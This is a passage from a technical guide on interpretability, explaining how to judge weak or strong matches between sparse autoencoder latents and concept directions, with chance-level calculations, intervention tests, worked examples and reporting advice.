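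A search for the latent that best correlates with a score also has a chance level. With $M$ latents and $n$ independent texts, the best correlation for an unrelated score is about $\sqrt{2 \ln M / n}$, by the same reasoning as for cosines. For 24,576 latents, that is 0.14 with 1,000 texts and 0.04 with 10,000. With 16 prompts the formula gives more than 1, so some latent will probably correlate almost perfectly by luck. Counting texts is safer than counting tokens, since neighbouring tokens are not independent. Latents that rarely fire raise the chance level above this estimate, so a better way to measure it is to pair each text's scores with the latent activations from a different text of the same length and repeat the search.

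The correlation also depends on the choice of texts. If half are medical and half are general, any latent that fires more on the medical half, even one for citations, will correlate with the medical score. Correlation within the medical texts alone is better evidence of a match, because there the latent has to rise and fall with the score from one token to the next.

Sparse activations also keep correlations low. Suppose the concept score has a bell-shaped distribution and a latent fires, always at the same strength, on exactly the 1% of tokens with the highest scores. The agreement could hardly be better, but the correlation is only 0.27 because the score also varies over the 99% of tokens where the latent does not fire. AUROC avoids this problem. With the tokens where the latent fires as positive examples and the rest as negatives, the concept score has an AUROC of 1.

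### Similar activity, different angles

The clearest evidence that comparing features by angle and by activity can give different results comes from models that handle both images and text. These models map pictures and captions into a shared space, so the cosine between an image feature and a text feature is well defined. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings from the same model. They ran pairs of pictures and captions through both SAEs and looked for an image latent and a text latent that tended to be active on the same pairs.

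They kept pairs of latents with an activation correlation of at least 0.6 and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between each pair's decoder vectors. For comparison, they did the same for two SAEs trained on the same kind of input from different random seeds.

| SAEs compared | Mean cosine distance | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Image and image | 0.168 | 0.83 |
| Text and text | 0.170 | 0.83 |
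| Image and text | 0.560 | 0.44 |

In the first two rows, latents with similar activity also point in similar directions, so a cosine search would have found most of these matches. In the third row, a search with a cosine threshold of 0.7 would have missed many matches. One image latent and one text latent both responded to baseball, with a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine of 0.58.

Some of the gap between images and text comes from features that are hard to estimate. When Lee and colleagues kept only pairs in which both features were among the 5% most reproducible across training runs, the mean distance fell from 0.56 to about 0.27, which is still well above zero. Two latents with a correlation of 0.6 could also represent related concepts rather than the same one. To check this, Lee and colleagues picked the image latent and the text latent that best detected each of 65 object categories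 that people had labelled in the pictures, without using the correlation between the latents. The mean distance was 0.511, so the result does not depend on how they paired the latents.

Directions from two different sites can have a low cosine with almost any degree of agreement in activity. This applies to layers of a language model as well as to images and captions, which are an extreme case. Within one site, the first two rows suggest that the angle is usually a decent guide to agreement in activity.

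Latents with similar decoder directions can also have different firing patterns. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) followed an SAE with 2,048 latents through its training on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Yang recorded each latent's activations on 50,000 tokens and compared firing patterns by taking the cosine between these lists. Between the random starting point and the end of training, the best one-to-one matching of decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.895, while the corresponding average for firing patterns was 0.13. The matched cosine for decoder vectors never fell below 0.984 from one saved checkpoint to the next, although the firing patterns changed a great deal early in training.

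The decoder cosine of 0.895 means that the decoder vectors stayed close to where they started, while training changed which tokens each latent fired on. Yang explains the high cosines partly by the size of the dictionary, arguing that two large sets of random vectors can be paired almost perfectly. This can't be right for an SAE of this size, because in 768 dimensions the closest of 2,048 random vectors has a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given direction.

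The result is less worrying for a finished SAE, since hardly anyone would use one with an untrained encoder. It matters more when someone continues training an SAE on new data, such as chat transcripts, and then uses decoder cosines to argue that the latents still mean the same thing. The old explanations of the latents could be out of date even if all the cosines are above 0.98.

### Concepts that no single latent follows

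Some concepts are hard to match by either method because they take a range of values. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked at concepts such as days of the week, colours, temperatures and years in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for the days form something like a circle, with neighbouring days next to each other. Such a curved shape, with few dimensions of its own, is called a manifold.

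Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs cover such shapes in pieces, with each latent responding to a limited range of values. When the concept was calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that followed the decade. Across different SAEs, the decoder vectors were only weakly aligned. Activations on random text were slightly more consistent but showed no clear alignment. But on data for one concept, the SAEs agreed strongly. The dictionaries had divided the same shape in different ways, but each dictionary's latents, taken together, contained similar information about it.

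A mean-difference direction for "mentions a day of the week" would be hard to match to a single latent. Suppose half the texts mention a day, each day equally often, and the concept score is 1 on those texts and 0 on the rest. A perfect latent for Tuesday fires on one in 14 texts, and its correlation with the score is 0.28. The sum of all seven day latents has a correlation of 1. When the best single correlation is low, it is therefore worth trying to sum the activations of several candidates and correlate the total with the score.

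It is harder to find out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took the three best latents for each of three concepts and tested five measures of similarity. Neither decoder cosines nor ordinary correlations between the latents' activations separated the groups. The Tuesday and Wednesday latents, for example, rarely fire on the same token, so their correlation is near zero or slightly negative, much like that of two unrelated latents. Two measures worked better. One was the probability that a latent fires given that another does. The other came from an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or apart after allowing for how often each one fires. The test covered only nine latents, but it shows that co-activation can also fail to group related latents, depending on how it is measured.

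### From correlation to intervention

A direction and a latent can be highly correlated without representing the same concept. A latent for hospital names would correlate with a medical direction because hospital names appear in medical texts. If the two come from different layers, the latent may represent something the model computed from the concept, such as which specialist a patient should see. Both could also respond to something else, such as formal prose. Choosing better texts can rule out some of these explanations, but only an intervention shows how the model uses the direction or the latent.

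Removing a latent $j$ from an activation takes away its own contribution and leaves everything else, including the reconstruction error:

$$h' = h - f_j(h)\,d_j$$

Removing a concept direction usually means setting the activation's component along $u$ to a neutral value, such as its average over the negative examples, $\mu_-$:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu_-)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

The two operations can have different effects even if $u$ and $d_j$ are identical. The first changes nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive, while the second changes almost every token, so it is useful to record both how far each one moved the activations and how it affected the output.

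Steering adds $\alpha u$ or $\alpha d_j$ without using the encoder. If $c$ is the cosine between $u$ and $d_j$, the two additions differ by a vector of length $\alpha\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. At a cosine of 0.9997 this is about 2% of $\alpha$, so steering with the latent must have nearly the same effect as steering with the direction, and the test adds little. At a cosine of 0.5 the difference is as long as the additions themselves. A steering comparison is most informative there, because it is hard to predict from the angle whether the effects will be similar.

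A perturbation test, a more general version of steering, adds a direction at increasing lengths and records how far the model's next-token predictions shift. If the medical direction produces the same shift as the matched latent at half the length, the model is more sensitive to the medical direction. This need not mean that the direction represents medicine better, since a mean difference can include several things that the model responds to. Other latents and directions for unrelated concepts are fairer baselines than uniformly random directions, which are easy to beat, as Daniel's experiments on GPT-2 small showed. The test should also measure whether the right words became more likely, because a large change in the output could simply be damage.

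### An audit of matched latents in a small artificial model

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tests how often a good cosine goes with a good intervention. Most of its evidence comes from an artificial model in which the true features are known. The model squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions and tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Here $x$ lists the feature strengths, 95% of which are zero on average, and each column of $W$ is the true direction of one feature. Training gives less weight to the later features, and the model drops the 10 least important ones, which leaves 22 to audit.

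The audit used two TopK SAEs with 128 latents, one with 4 active at a time and one with 13. The first is the good SAE, in which every one of the 22 features had a decoder vector with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. The second is deliberately poor. Each feature was paired with its closest latent, and each pair went through three tests:

- The firing test shows the model 500 inputs in which only that feature is present and counts how often the latent fires.
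- The ablation test sets the latent to zero on such inputs. It divides the drop in the feature's output by the average change in all the other outputs. A ratio of 1 means that the removal affected the feature no more than anything else.
- The steering test switches the latent on when the feature is absent, using the sign of the cosine, and calculates the same kind of ratio for the rise in the feature's output.

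In the first run, the median ablation ratio was 169 for the good SAE and exactly zero for the poor one. The poor SAE's median was zero because the matched latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features (77%), so there was nothing to remove. In the good SAE, the matched latent never fired for two features (9%), both with absolute cosines above 0.9999.

The 77% figure shows that the nearest latent in a poor SAE is often silent, which is much less surprising than finding silent latents among matches that passed the 0.90 threshold. The paper's abstract describes these 17 features as having passed, but only about 11% of features in the poor SAE did, which is two or three out of 22. Most of the 17 must therefore have had lower cosines, and the text identifies only one that passed, at 0.92.

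The paper then repeated the experiment with a pipeline that gives the same result every time on a given system. This changed the numbers for the poor SAE a lot.

| | Good SAE, first run | Good SAE, rerun | Poor SAE, first run | Poor SAE, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a match of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | about 11% | 18 of 22 |
| Silent matches | 2 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
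| Median ablation ratio | 169 | 134 | 0 | 68 |

The last two figures for silent matches are not directly comparable, because the first-run figure includes every feature and the rerun figure includes only those above the threshold. The poor SAE was also much better in the rerun, with 18 features above 0.90. The paper treats the rerun as a sign that the finding is robust, because silent matches appeared again. The rerun does support the claim that they exist, but the drop from 77% to 17% suggests that neither figure should be quoted as typical of how common they are.

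### Why a near-perfect match can stay silent

All five silent matches in the rerun come from the pairs of opposite features described earlier, where one latent is the closest match for both features but fires for only one. In the good SAE, features 1 and 8 are one such pair. Their shared latent points towards feature 1, and removing it affects that feature 535 times as much as the others, but it never fires for feature 8.

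This is expected from the signed cosine for feature 8, which is −0.9997, but taking the absolute value discards the sign. The next step is to look for the latent with the highest positive cosine. If the SAE reconstructs feature 8 reasonably well, some other latent or combination of latents must fire for it, and the search by absolute cosine may have missed a good match with a slightly smaller value.

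A latent can also be silent despite a positive cosine if its activation is consistently outside the top *k*. The evidence for this at high cosines is thin. The rerun has only one example, a feature in the poor SAE with a cosine of 0.924, and it was so close to the cut-off that tiny rounding differences made it count as a silent match on Windows but not on Linux. Feature absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of the general one, is better documented in real language models.

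Among pairs that fired, a higher cosine usually meant a more specific effect. In the rerun, the correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of the ablation ratio was 0.86 for the good SAE and 0.47 for the poor one. The cosine is therefore less reliable in a poor dictionary, where a check is most needed, although with about 20 pairs in each SAE, the difference could be partly luck.

### Latents that steer but do not detect

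The silent latents failed the ablation test completely, but they worked very well for steering. Setting the latent for features 1 and 8 to a negative value raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as the other features' outputs. The ratios for the other four silent matches ranged from 143 to 261, compared with medians of 38 and 17 for the two SAEs.

This makes sense because steering uses only the decoder vector. If that vector points away from feature 8, a negative multiple of it points towards feature 8, even if the encoder would never produce a negative activation. Someone who only wants to steer can therefore use a latent that never fires. But monitoring a model for a concept requires a latent that fires when the concept is present, and a successful steering experiment is no evidence of that.

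The firing test would have caught all five cases, and anyone who has recorded firing rates for the list of matches has already run the test.

### The same tests in GPT-2

In GPT-2 small, only seven of the 83 concepts had a match of at least 0.5, and one of the seven matched latents never fired on its concept's prompts. That is 14%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 58%.

"Never fired" is also a weaker statement here than in the artificial model. Each concept had eight positive prompts, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* read the activations only at the final token. A latent that fires on a quarter of such tokens would be silent on all eight prompts about 10% of the time. A latent could also fire earlier in the prompt, such as on the word "telescope" in a sentence about astronomy. Checking more prompts and token positions would settle whether the latent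 is really silent.

For the ablation test, the paper replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and measured the scores of words associated with each concept. Removing a matched latent changed the scores of its own concept's words 1.63 times as much as those of other concepts' words, at the median. For steering, the median ratio was 2.23. Both confidence intervals include 1, so the experiment can't show that matched latents affect their own concepts more than others. Both ratios are also far below those in the artificial model, which were above 100. Some of the difference is probably due to noisy concept directions and a small set of test words, but real models also have many features that affect the same words.

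The audit covered only 22 known features and two SAEs, with one training run for each SAE in the rerun. It also presented the features one at a time, whereas a real activation contains many at once. It is good evidence that a latent can be inactive even when its cosine with a feature is near 1, but weak evidence about how often this happens in practice.

### Which side of a mismatch to trust

When a concept direction and its best latent disagree, neither is necessarily wrong, but testing both on practical tasks gives some idea of which is more likely to be useful. In the largest such comparison, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models at two layers each. They took the concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. The test texts included difficult negatives, which used a word related to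 the concept but in a different sense.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The mean difference did best at detection among these methods, and the latent chosen by its description did much worse. But about 90% of the gap disappeared when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the latent instead, so most of the problem was that the descriptions were inaccurate about when the latents fire. The dictionaries often contained a latent that detected the concept nearly as well as the mean difference did. This is a reason to test candidate latents on examples when checking a direction, and to be sceptical of their published labels.

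The benchmark may also overstate how well the mean difference performs. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so vocabulary alone was enough for most of the task. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negative ones. Any difference in style between the two models' texts therefore helps the mean difference, but not the latent chosen by its description.

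Concepts are harder to detect when they are rare. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, which left only about 1% positive, the F1 score at layer 10 of the smaller model fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the mean difference and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the latent chosen by its description. A latent that seems acceptable on a balanced set can produce far too many false alarms in ordinary text.

For steering, language-model judges scored how well each response expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The mean difference again did better than the latents, but asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, far above either. The trained probe was almost as good as the mean difference at detection but less than half as good at steering, as one would expect if a probe's weights are a filter for reading the concept and a mean difference is a pattern for writing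 it. Choosing the SAE latent that detects best slightly lowered the steering score.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team avoided some of the benchmark's weaknesses in a project on detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They tested on new datasets and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. Linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, even on the new data. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data, and although about 20 latents could, they did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

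They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, so the probe had access to every latent at once. This probe was also significantly worse on new data than one trained on the original activations, so some of the information about harmful intent must have been in the reconstruction error. In a case like this, a weak match is a poor reason to doubt the direction, because the direction works on new data and the SAE has lost part of what makes it work. Still, Smith and colleagues point out that harmful intent may not be a basic concept in the model. The probe could be combining many other concepts, and the lack of a single latent for harmful intent might then not be a flaw in the SAE.

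The SAE was more useful for finding faults in the data. Smith and colleagues saw from its latents that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before the main tests. The probes might otherwise have learned to detect brackets.

Steering with a single latent is sometimes the better choice, as with the anger vector for GPT-2 XL, but it often fails for concepts with a range of values. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is because a latent may cover only one part of a curved shape. Pushing hard along that latent would then move the activation off the shape, to values that ordinary text never produces.

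The most direct way to judge a mismatch is to look at the tokens where the direction and the latent disagree. One can run both over new text and collect passages that have a high concept score but don't activate the latent, along with passages that activate the latent but have a low score. Suppose the concept is medicine. If the first group is full of medical writing, the latent is too narrow. If it is mostly formal writing on other subjects, the direction has picked up something besides medicine. A few dozen passages of each kind are usually enough to see a pattern, and someone who doesn't know which group each passage came from should label them.

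## Working out why a match is weak

A low best-match cosine can have at least six causes, and only one of them is evidence against the concept. The table lists the causes, starting with the easiest to test. The first two tests reuse saved activations, the third needs one more run of the same texts, and the fourth and fifth also use the SAE's encoder. The last needs new texts and interventions on the model.

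| Possible cause | Test | Result that confirms it | Result that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign or preprocessing | Search the decoder vectors by absolute cosine, after applying the SAE's own preprocessing | A strong negative match turns up, or the best match rises sharply | The best match hardly changes |
| Noisy direction | Compute the ceiling from random half-splits of the examples | The ceiling is low, and more examples improve the match | The ceiling is far above the match |
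| Different site | Recompute the direction from the same texts at the SAE's site | The best match rises clearly | The best match stays about the same |
| Concept left in the reconstruction error | Measure the unreconstructed share $r$ and the cosine between the rebuilt and original directions | $r$ is well above its value for other concepts, and the cosine is low | $r$ is typical, and the cosine is high |
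| Concept spread over many latents | Fit the direction with a small set of decoder vectors, and do the same for unrelated directions | The fit is much better than for unrelated directions | The fit is no better than for unrelated directions |
| No usable concept direction in the model | Try to detect the concept in new texts with the direction and with a trained probe, then remove and add the direction | Detection is no better than guessing, and the interventions have no specific effect | Detection works, and the interventions change related outputs more than unrelated directions do |

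Several causes can apply at once, so it is worth finishing the list even after one test finds something.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the fifth test on LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. They computed mean differences between pairs of image classes, then looked for a weighted sum of a few decoder vectors with a high cosine to each difference. About 20 latents were enough to reproduce most of the original vector's steering effect, and individual neurons gave a worse approximation. Steering with the fitted sum is a useful addition to the test, because a high cosine alone does not show that the fit kept the part of the vector that affects behaviour.

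Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, do a similar test on image models but allow only positive amounts of each latent. This is too strict for most mean differences, which usually contain negative amounts as well. Their interpretation is more useful here: they treat human-labelled concepts as a partial reference for judging an SAE, and doubt the SAE if its latents cannot rebuild any of them. By the same reasoning, a weak match for a concept that has passed other tests is evidence against the SAE's dictionary.

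For the last test, a trained probe gives better evidence than the latents. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a neutrino with an AUROC of 0.925, although no single SAE latent passed the paper's criteria for this task. The probe had a large advantage over any one latent because it had labels and could combine all 256 dimensions, but its result still shows that the information was in the model. The test includes interventions because a probe can also find information that the model does not use. Even a clear failure shows only that there is no usable direction at one site. The model could still represent the concept at another layer, or in a form that no single direction captures.

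### An invented case, from 0.12 to a verdict

In this invented example, someone has a direction for sarcasm from an earlier project, computed from 60 sarcastic and 60 sincere comments. It comes from the residual stream after layer 18 of a model with 2,048 dimensions. The only SAE available has 32,768 latents and reads the stream after layer 12. The best match is latent 20417, with a cosine of 0.12.

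The simple formula gives a chance level of 0.10. To get a more realistic estimate, the researcher splits the sincere comments into two random groups 200 times and searches the dictionary with the difference between each pair of groups. Of these 200 directions, 90 have a best match of at least 0.12. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds 1 to both the count and the total when computing a p-value, which avoids a p-value of exactly zero when no random direction does as well. Here the p-value is 91/201, or 0.45, so the match is no better than chance.

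1. **Sign and preprocessing.** The strongest negative cosine is only −0.11. The old code had divided each entry by its standard deviation, which this SAE does not do. Undoing the division moves the best match from 0.117 to 0.121, so this was a real mistake but not the cause.

2. **Noise.** The split-half cosine is 0.60, which gives a ceiling of 0.87. Noise could lower a perfect match to 0.87, but not to 0.12.

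3. **Site.** The researcher recomputes the direction after layer 12 from the same comments. Latent 20417 is again the best match, now at 0.31. None of 200 new random splits reaches that, so the p-value is 1/201, or 0.005. The cosine between the old and new directions is 0.38, and 0.38 × 0.31 is 0.12, so the change of site can explain the whole drop from 0.31. But the ceiling at layer 12 is 0.88, so 0.31 is still weak.

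4. **Reconstruction error.** The SAE fails to rebuild 22% of the mean difference, compared with 18 to 27% for five other concepts. The rebuilt direction has a cosine of 0.93 with the original. The dictionary therefore covers the direction about as well as it covers others.

5. **Spread.** Twelve latents account for 58% of the mean difference. A fitted sum of their decoder vectors has a cosine of 0.77 with the direction, while sums of twelve latents typically reach only 0.41 for the random splits. Nine of the twelve fire on things like exaggerated praise and mock agreement, and three fire on punctuation. The direction is mostly sarcasm, spread over several latents, with some punctuation mixed in.

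6. **Usable direction.** On 400 new comments from another website, the layer-12 direction detects sarcasm with an AUROC of 0.88. Removing it lowers the model's accuracy on questions about what the writers meant from 81% to 62%. Removing any of five unrelated concept directions costs at most 3 percentage points.

The model has a usable sarcasm direction after layer 12, and the SAE represents most of it with about a dozen latents. Spreading the direction across those latents lowered the best cosine from a possible 0.88 to 0.31, and comparing at the wrong site lowered it further to 0.12. The results would have counted against a usable direction if detection in the last step had been close to 0.5, a trained probe had done no better, and removing the direction had hurt performance no more than removing an unrelated one.

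### How much a weak match should change a belief

In the GPT-2 census, 76 of 83 ordinary concepts, or 92%, missed the cosine threshold of 0.5. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a concept is real, in the sense that the model has a usable direction for it at the SAE's site. They run the same check and get a weak match. If 92% of real concepts miss the threshold and false ones always do, Bayes' rule gives

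$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{weak}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.92}{0.80 \times 0.92 + 0.20 \times 1} = \frac{0.736}{0.936} \approx 0.79$$

The weak match lowers their confidence from 80% to 79%, because nearly all real concepts get one too.

This calculation assumes that GPT-2 small represents all 83 concepts at that site, but the assumption has little effect on the result. If the model lacked 20 of them, the miss rate among the 63 it does represent would be 56 out of 63, or 89%, and the result would be 78%. The small number of concepts also matters little. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is about 4% to 16%, and even a pass rate of 16% would give 77%.

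A bigger assumption is that eight prompts on each side are enough to estimate a direction. If they are not, many of the 76 misses are due to noise, and the 92% applies only to checks with equally few prompts. Assuming that false concepts always miss also makes the check look better than it may be, since hub latents can give them a passing score. If false concepts passed as often as real ones, a weak match would carry no information about whether a concept is real.

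A test is more informative if real concepts usually pass it. One can measure the pass rate by running the same search on 50 concepts whose directions have already passed detection and intervention tests at the SAE's site, using the same threshold and number of examples as for the concept in question. The next table again starts from 80% and assumes that false concepts always fail.

| Share of real concepts that pass | Confidence after a weak match |
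|---|---|
| 8% | 79% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 95% | 17% |

With 50 control concepts, a measured pass rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, so the 44% in the table could be from 31% to 57%. The controls should also resemble the concept being tested, because concrete concepts such as writing in capitals may pass far more often than abstract ones such as corrigibility. A test that uses the whole rebuilt direction, and not only the best latent, should have a higher pass rate because concepts spread over many latents can pass it.

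### A published case: persona directions in Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report a weak match between a latent and two concept directions. A crosscoder is like an SAE trained on two models at once, in which each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. This one compares Qwen 2.5 7B with a version that became harmful in other ways too after training on risky financial advice. Kassem and colleagues chose latent 14016 by comparing the lengths of its decoder vectors, and found that steering with it made even the original model give harmful answers.

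They then compared the latents with persona vectors, which are mean differences for character traits. Latent 14016 had the highest cosine of any latent with both the toxic persona vector (0.171) and the refusal persona vector (0.175).

Kassem and colleagues don't give a chance level, but by the simple formula, the best match for a random direction has a cosine of 0.074 with 3,584 dimensions and 17,920 latents. Both cosines are a little over twice that.

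The ranking is stronger evidence than the cosines. Kassem and colleagues had already picked out latent 14016 for other reasons, so if every latent were equally likely to come first, it would have had a 1 in 17,920 chance. But they are not equally likely, since a hub could be the closest latent to many personas. The same latent came first for both toxicity and refusal, which is suspicious, especially since the paper describes a separate latent that controls refusal. Computing the cosines of 14016 with fifty unrelated trait directions would show whether it is a hub.

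Kassem and colleagues note that earlier work found cosines approaching 0.4. They suggest that their latent combines several harmful behaviours, while earlier dictionaries had separate latents for specific personas. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, report similar figures for Llama 3.1 8B, with best matches of 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. Their crosscoder had 131,072 latents, which gives a chance level of 0.076 under the formula. The Qwen crosscoder's chance level is almost the same, so chance does not explain the difference in cosines.

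Combining behaviours would lower the latent's cosine with each one, but an equal sum of six perpendicular behaviours still has a cosine of 0.41 with each, and it takes about 33 to bring the cosine down to 0.175. Kassem and colleagues also trained a dictionary with about 114,000 latents, around six of which were related latents for different harmful behaviours. Comparing those six with the persona vectors would directly test their explanation.

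The site is at least as plausible a cause. Kassem and colleagues generally trained their crosscoders on a middle layer. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that persona directions in the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B turn sharply at layer 20 of 28, the layer that earlier work recommended for steering with most persona vectors. So a persona vector from layer 20 could have a low cosine with even the right latent in a middle layer. Kassem and colleagues do not state which layer their persona vectors came from, or which of the latent's two decoder vectors they used. That second choice could matter a lot, because the cosines between latents' two decoder vectors centred on only about 0.2 in their crosscoders.

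The cosines show that latent 14016 is closer to these two persona vectors than any other latent in the dictionary. The steering results support the conclusion that it also affects harmful behaviour. The cosines don't show that it represents a toxic persona, since only 3% of the persona vector's squared length lies along it, but they don't show that it represents something else either. Kassem and colleagues call the comparison an "auxiliary diagnostic", which seems about right.

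Jiralerspong and Bricken found higher cosines but emphasised how low they were, taking this as confirmation that the persona vectors were not redundant with features the crosscoder had learned. This is true of single latents, but their lists of the ten nearest latents suggest that the crosscoder had learned many of the vectors' parts. The list for evil includes latents for sadistic violence, manipulation and fraud. A weighted average of ten latents was also enough to transfer each persona to another model, Qwen3-8B, and steer it towards similar behaviour. The list for hallucination instead has latents for formal style, corporate language and numbered lists near the top, so that direction may partly represent the style of made-up answers.

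### What to report

A report of a weak match should include:

- the model version, layer, kind of output, normalisation and token positions, separately for the direction and the SAE
- the SAE's name, its number of live latents and the definition of a dead one
- the number of examples, the split-half cosine and the ceiling
- the best five or ten matches, with their signs and their firing rates on both sets of examples
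- the chance level, the method for generating unrelated directions, and the p-value
- the best match at the SAE's own site and, if the original direction came from elsewhere, the cosine between the two directions
- the unreconstructed share and the cosine of the rebuilt direction, with the same numbers for other concepts
- the results of detection and intervention on new texts
- the pass rate of known concepts in the same test
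- the number of concepts, layers and dictionaries in the search

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* recommends giving results for real models at several cosine thresholds and several layers, never as a single number. A good p-value is not enough to confirm a match. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) warns that an incorrect mapping can pass a similarity test, so it also helps to list the matched latent's cosines with other concepts.

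For the invented sarcasm case, the result could read:

> No single latent in this SAE is close to the sarcasm direction. The best match at the same site (latent 20417) has a cosine of 0.31, which is higher than the best match for any of the 200 control directions (p = 0.005) but well below the ceiling of 0.88. The SAE rebuilds the direction with a cosine of 0.93, mostly from about a dozen latents. The direction also detects sarcasm in new comments (AUROC 0.88), so the weak match is not evidence that the model lacks a sarcasm direction.

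Someone who stopped after the first comparison could write:

> The best match for the sarcasm direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12, which is no better than for control directions. The direction and the SAE come from different layers, and we have not repeated the comparison at the same layer. We therefore cannot say whether the SAE has a latent for sarcasm, or whether the model represents sarcasm at all.
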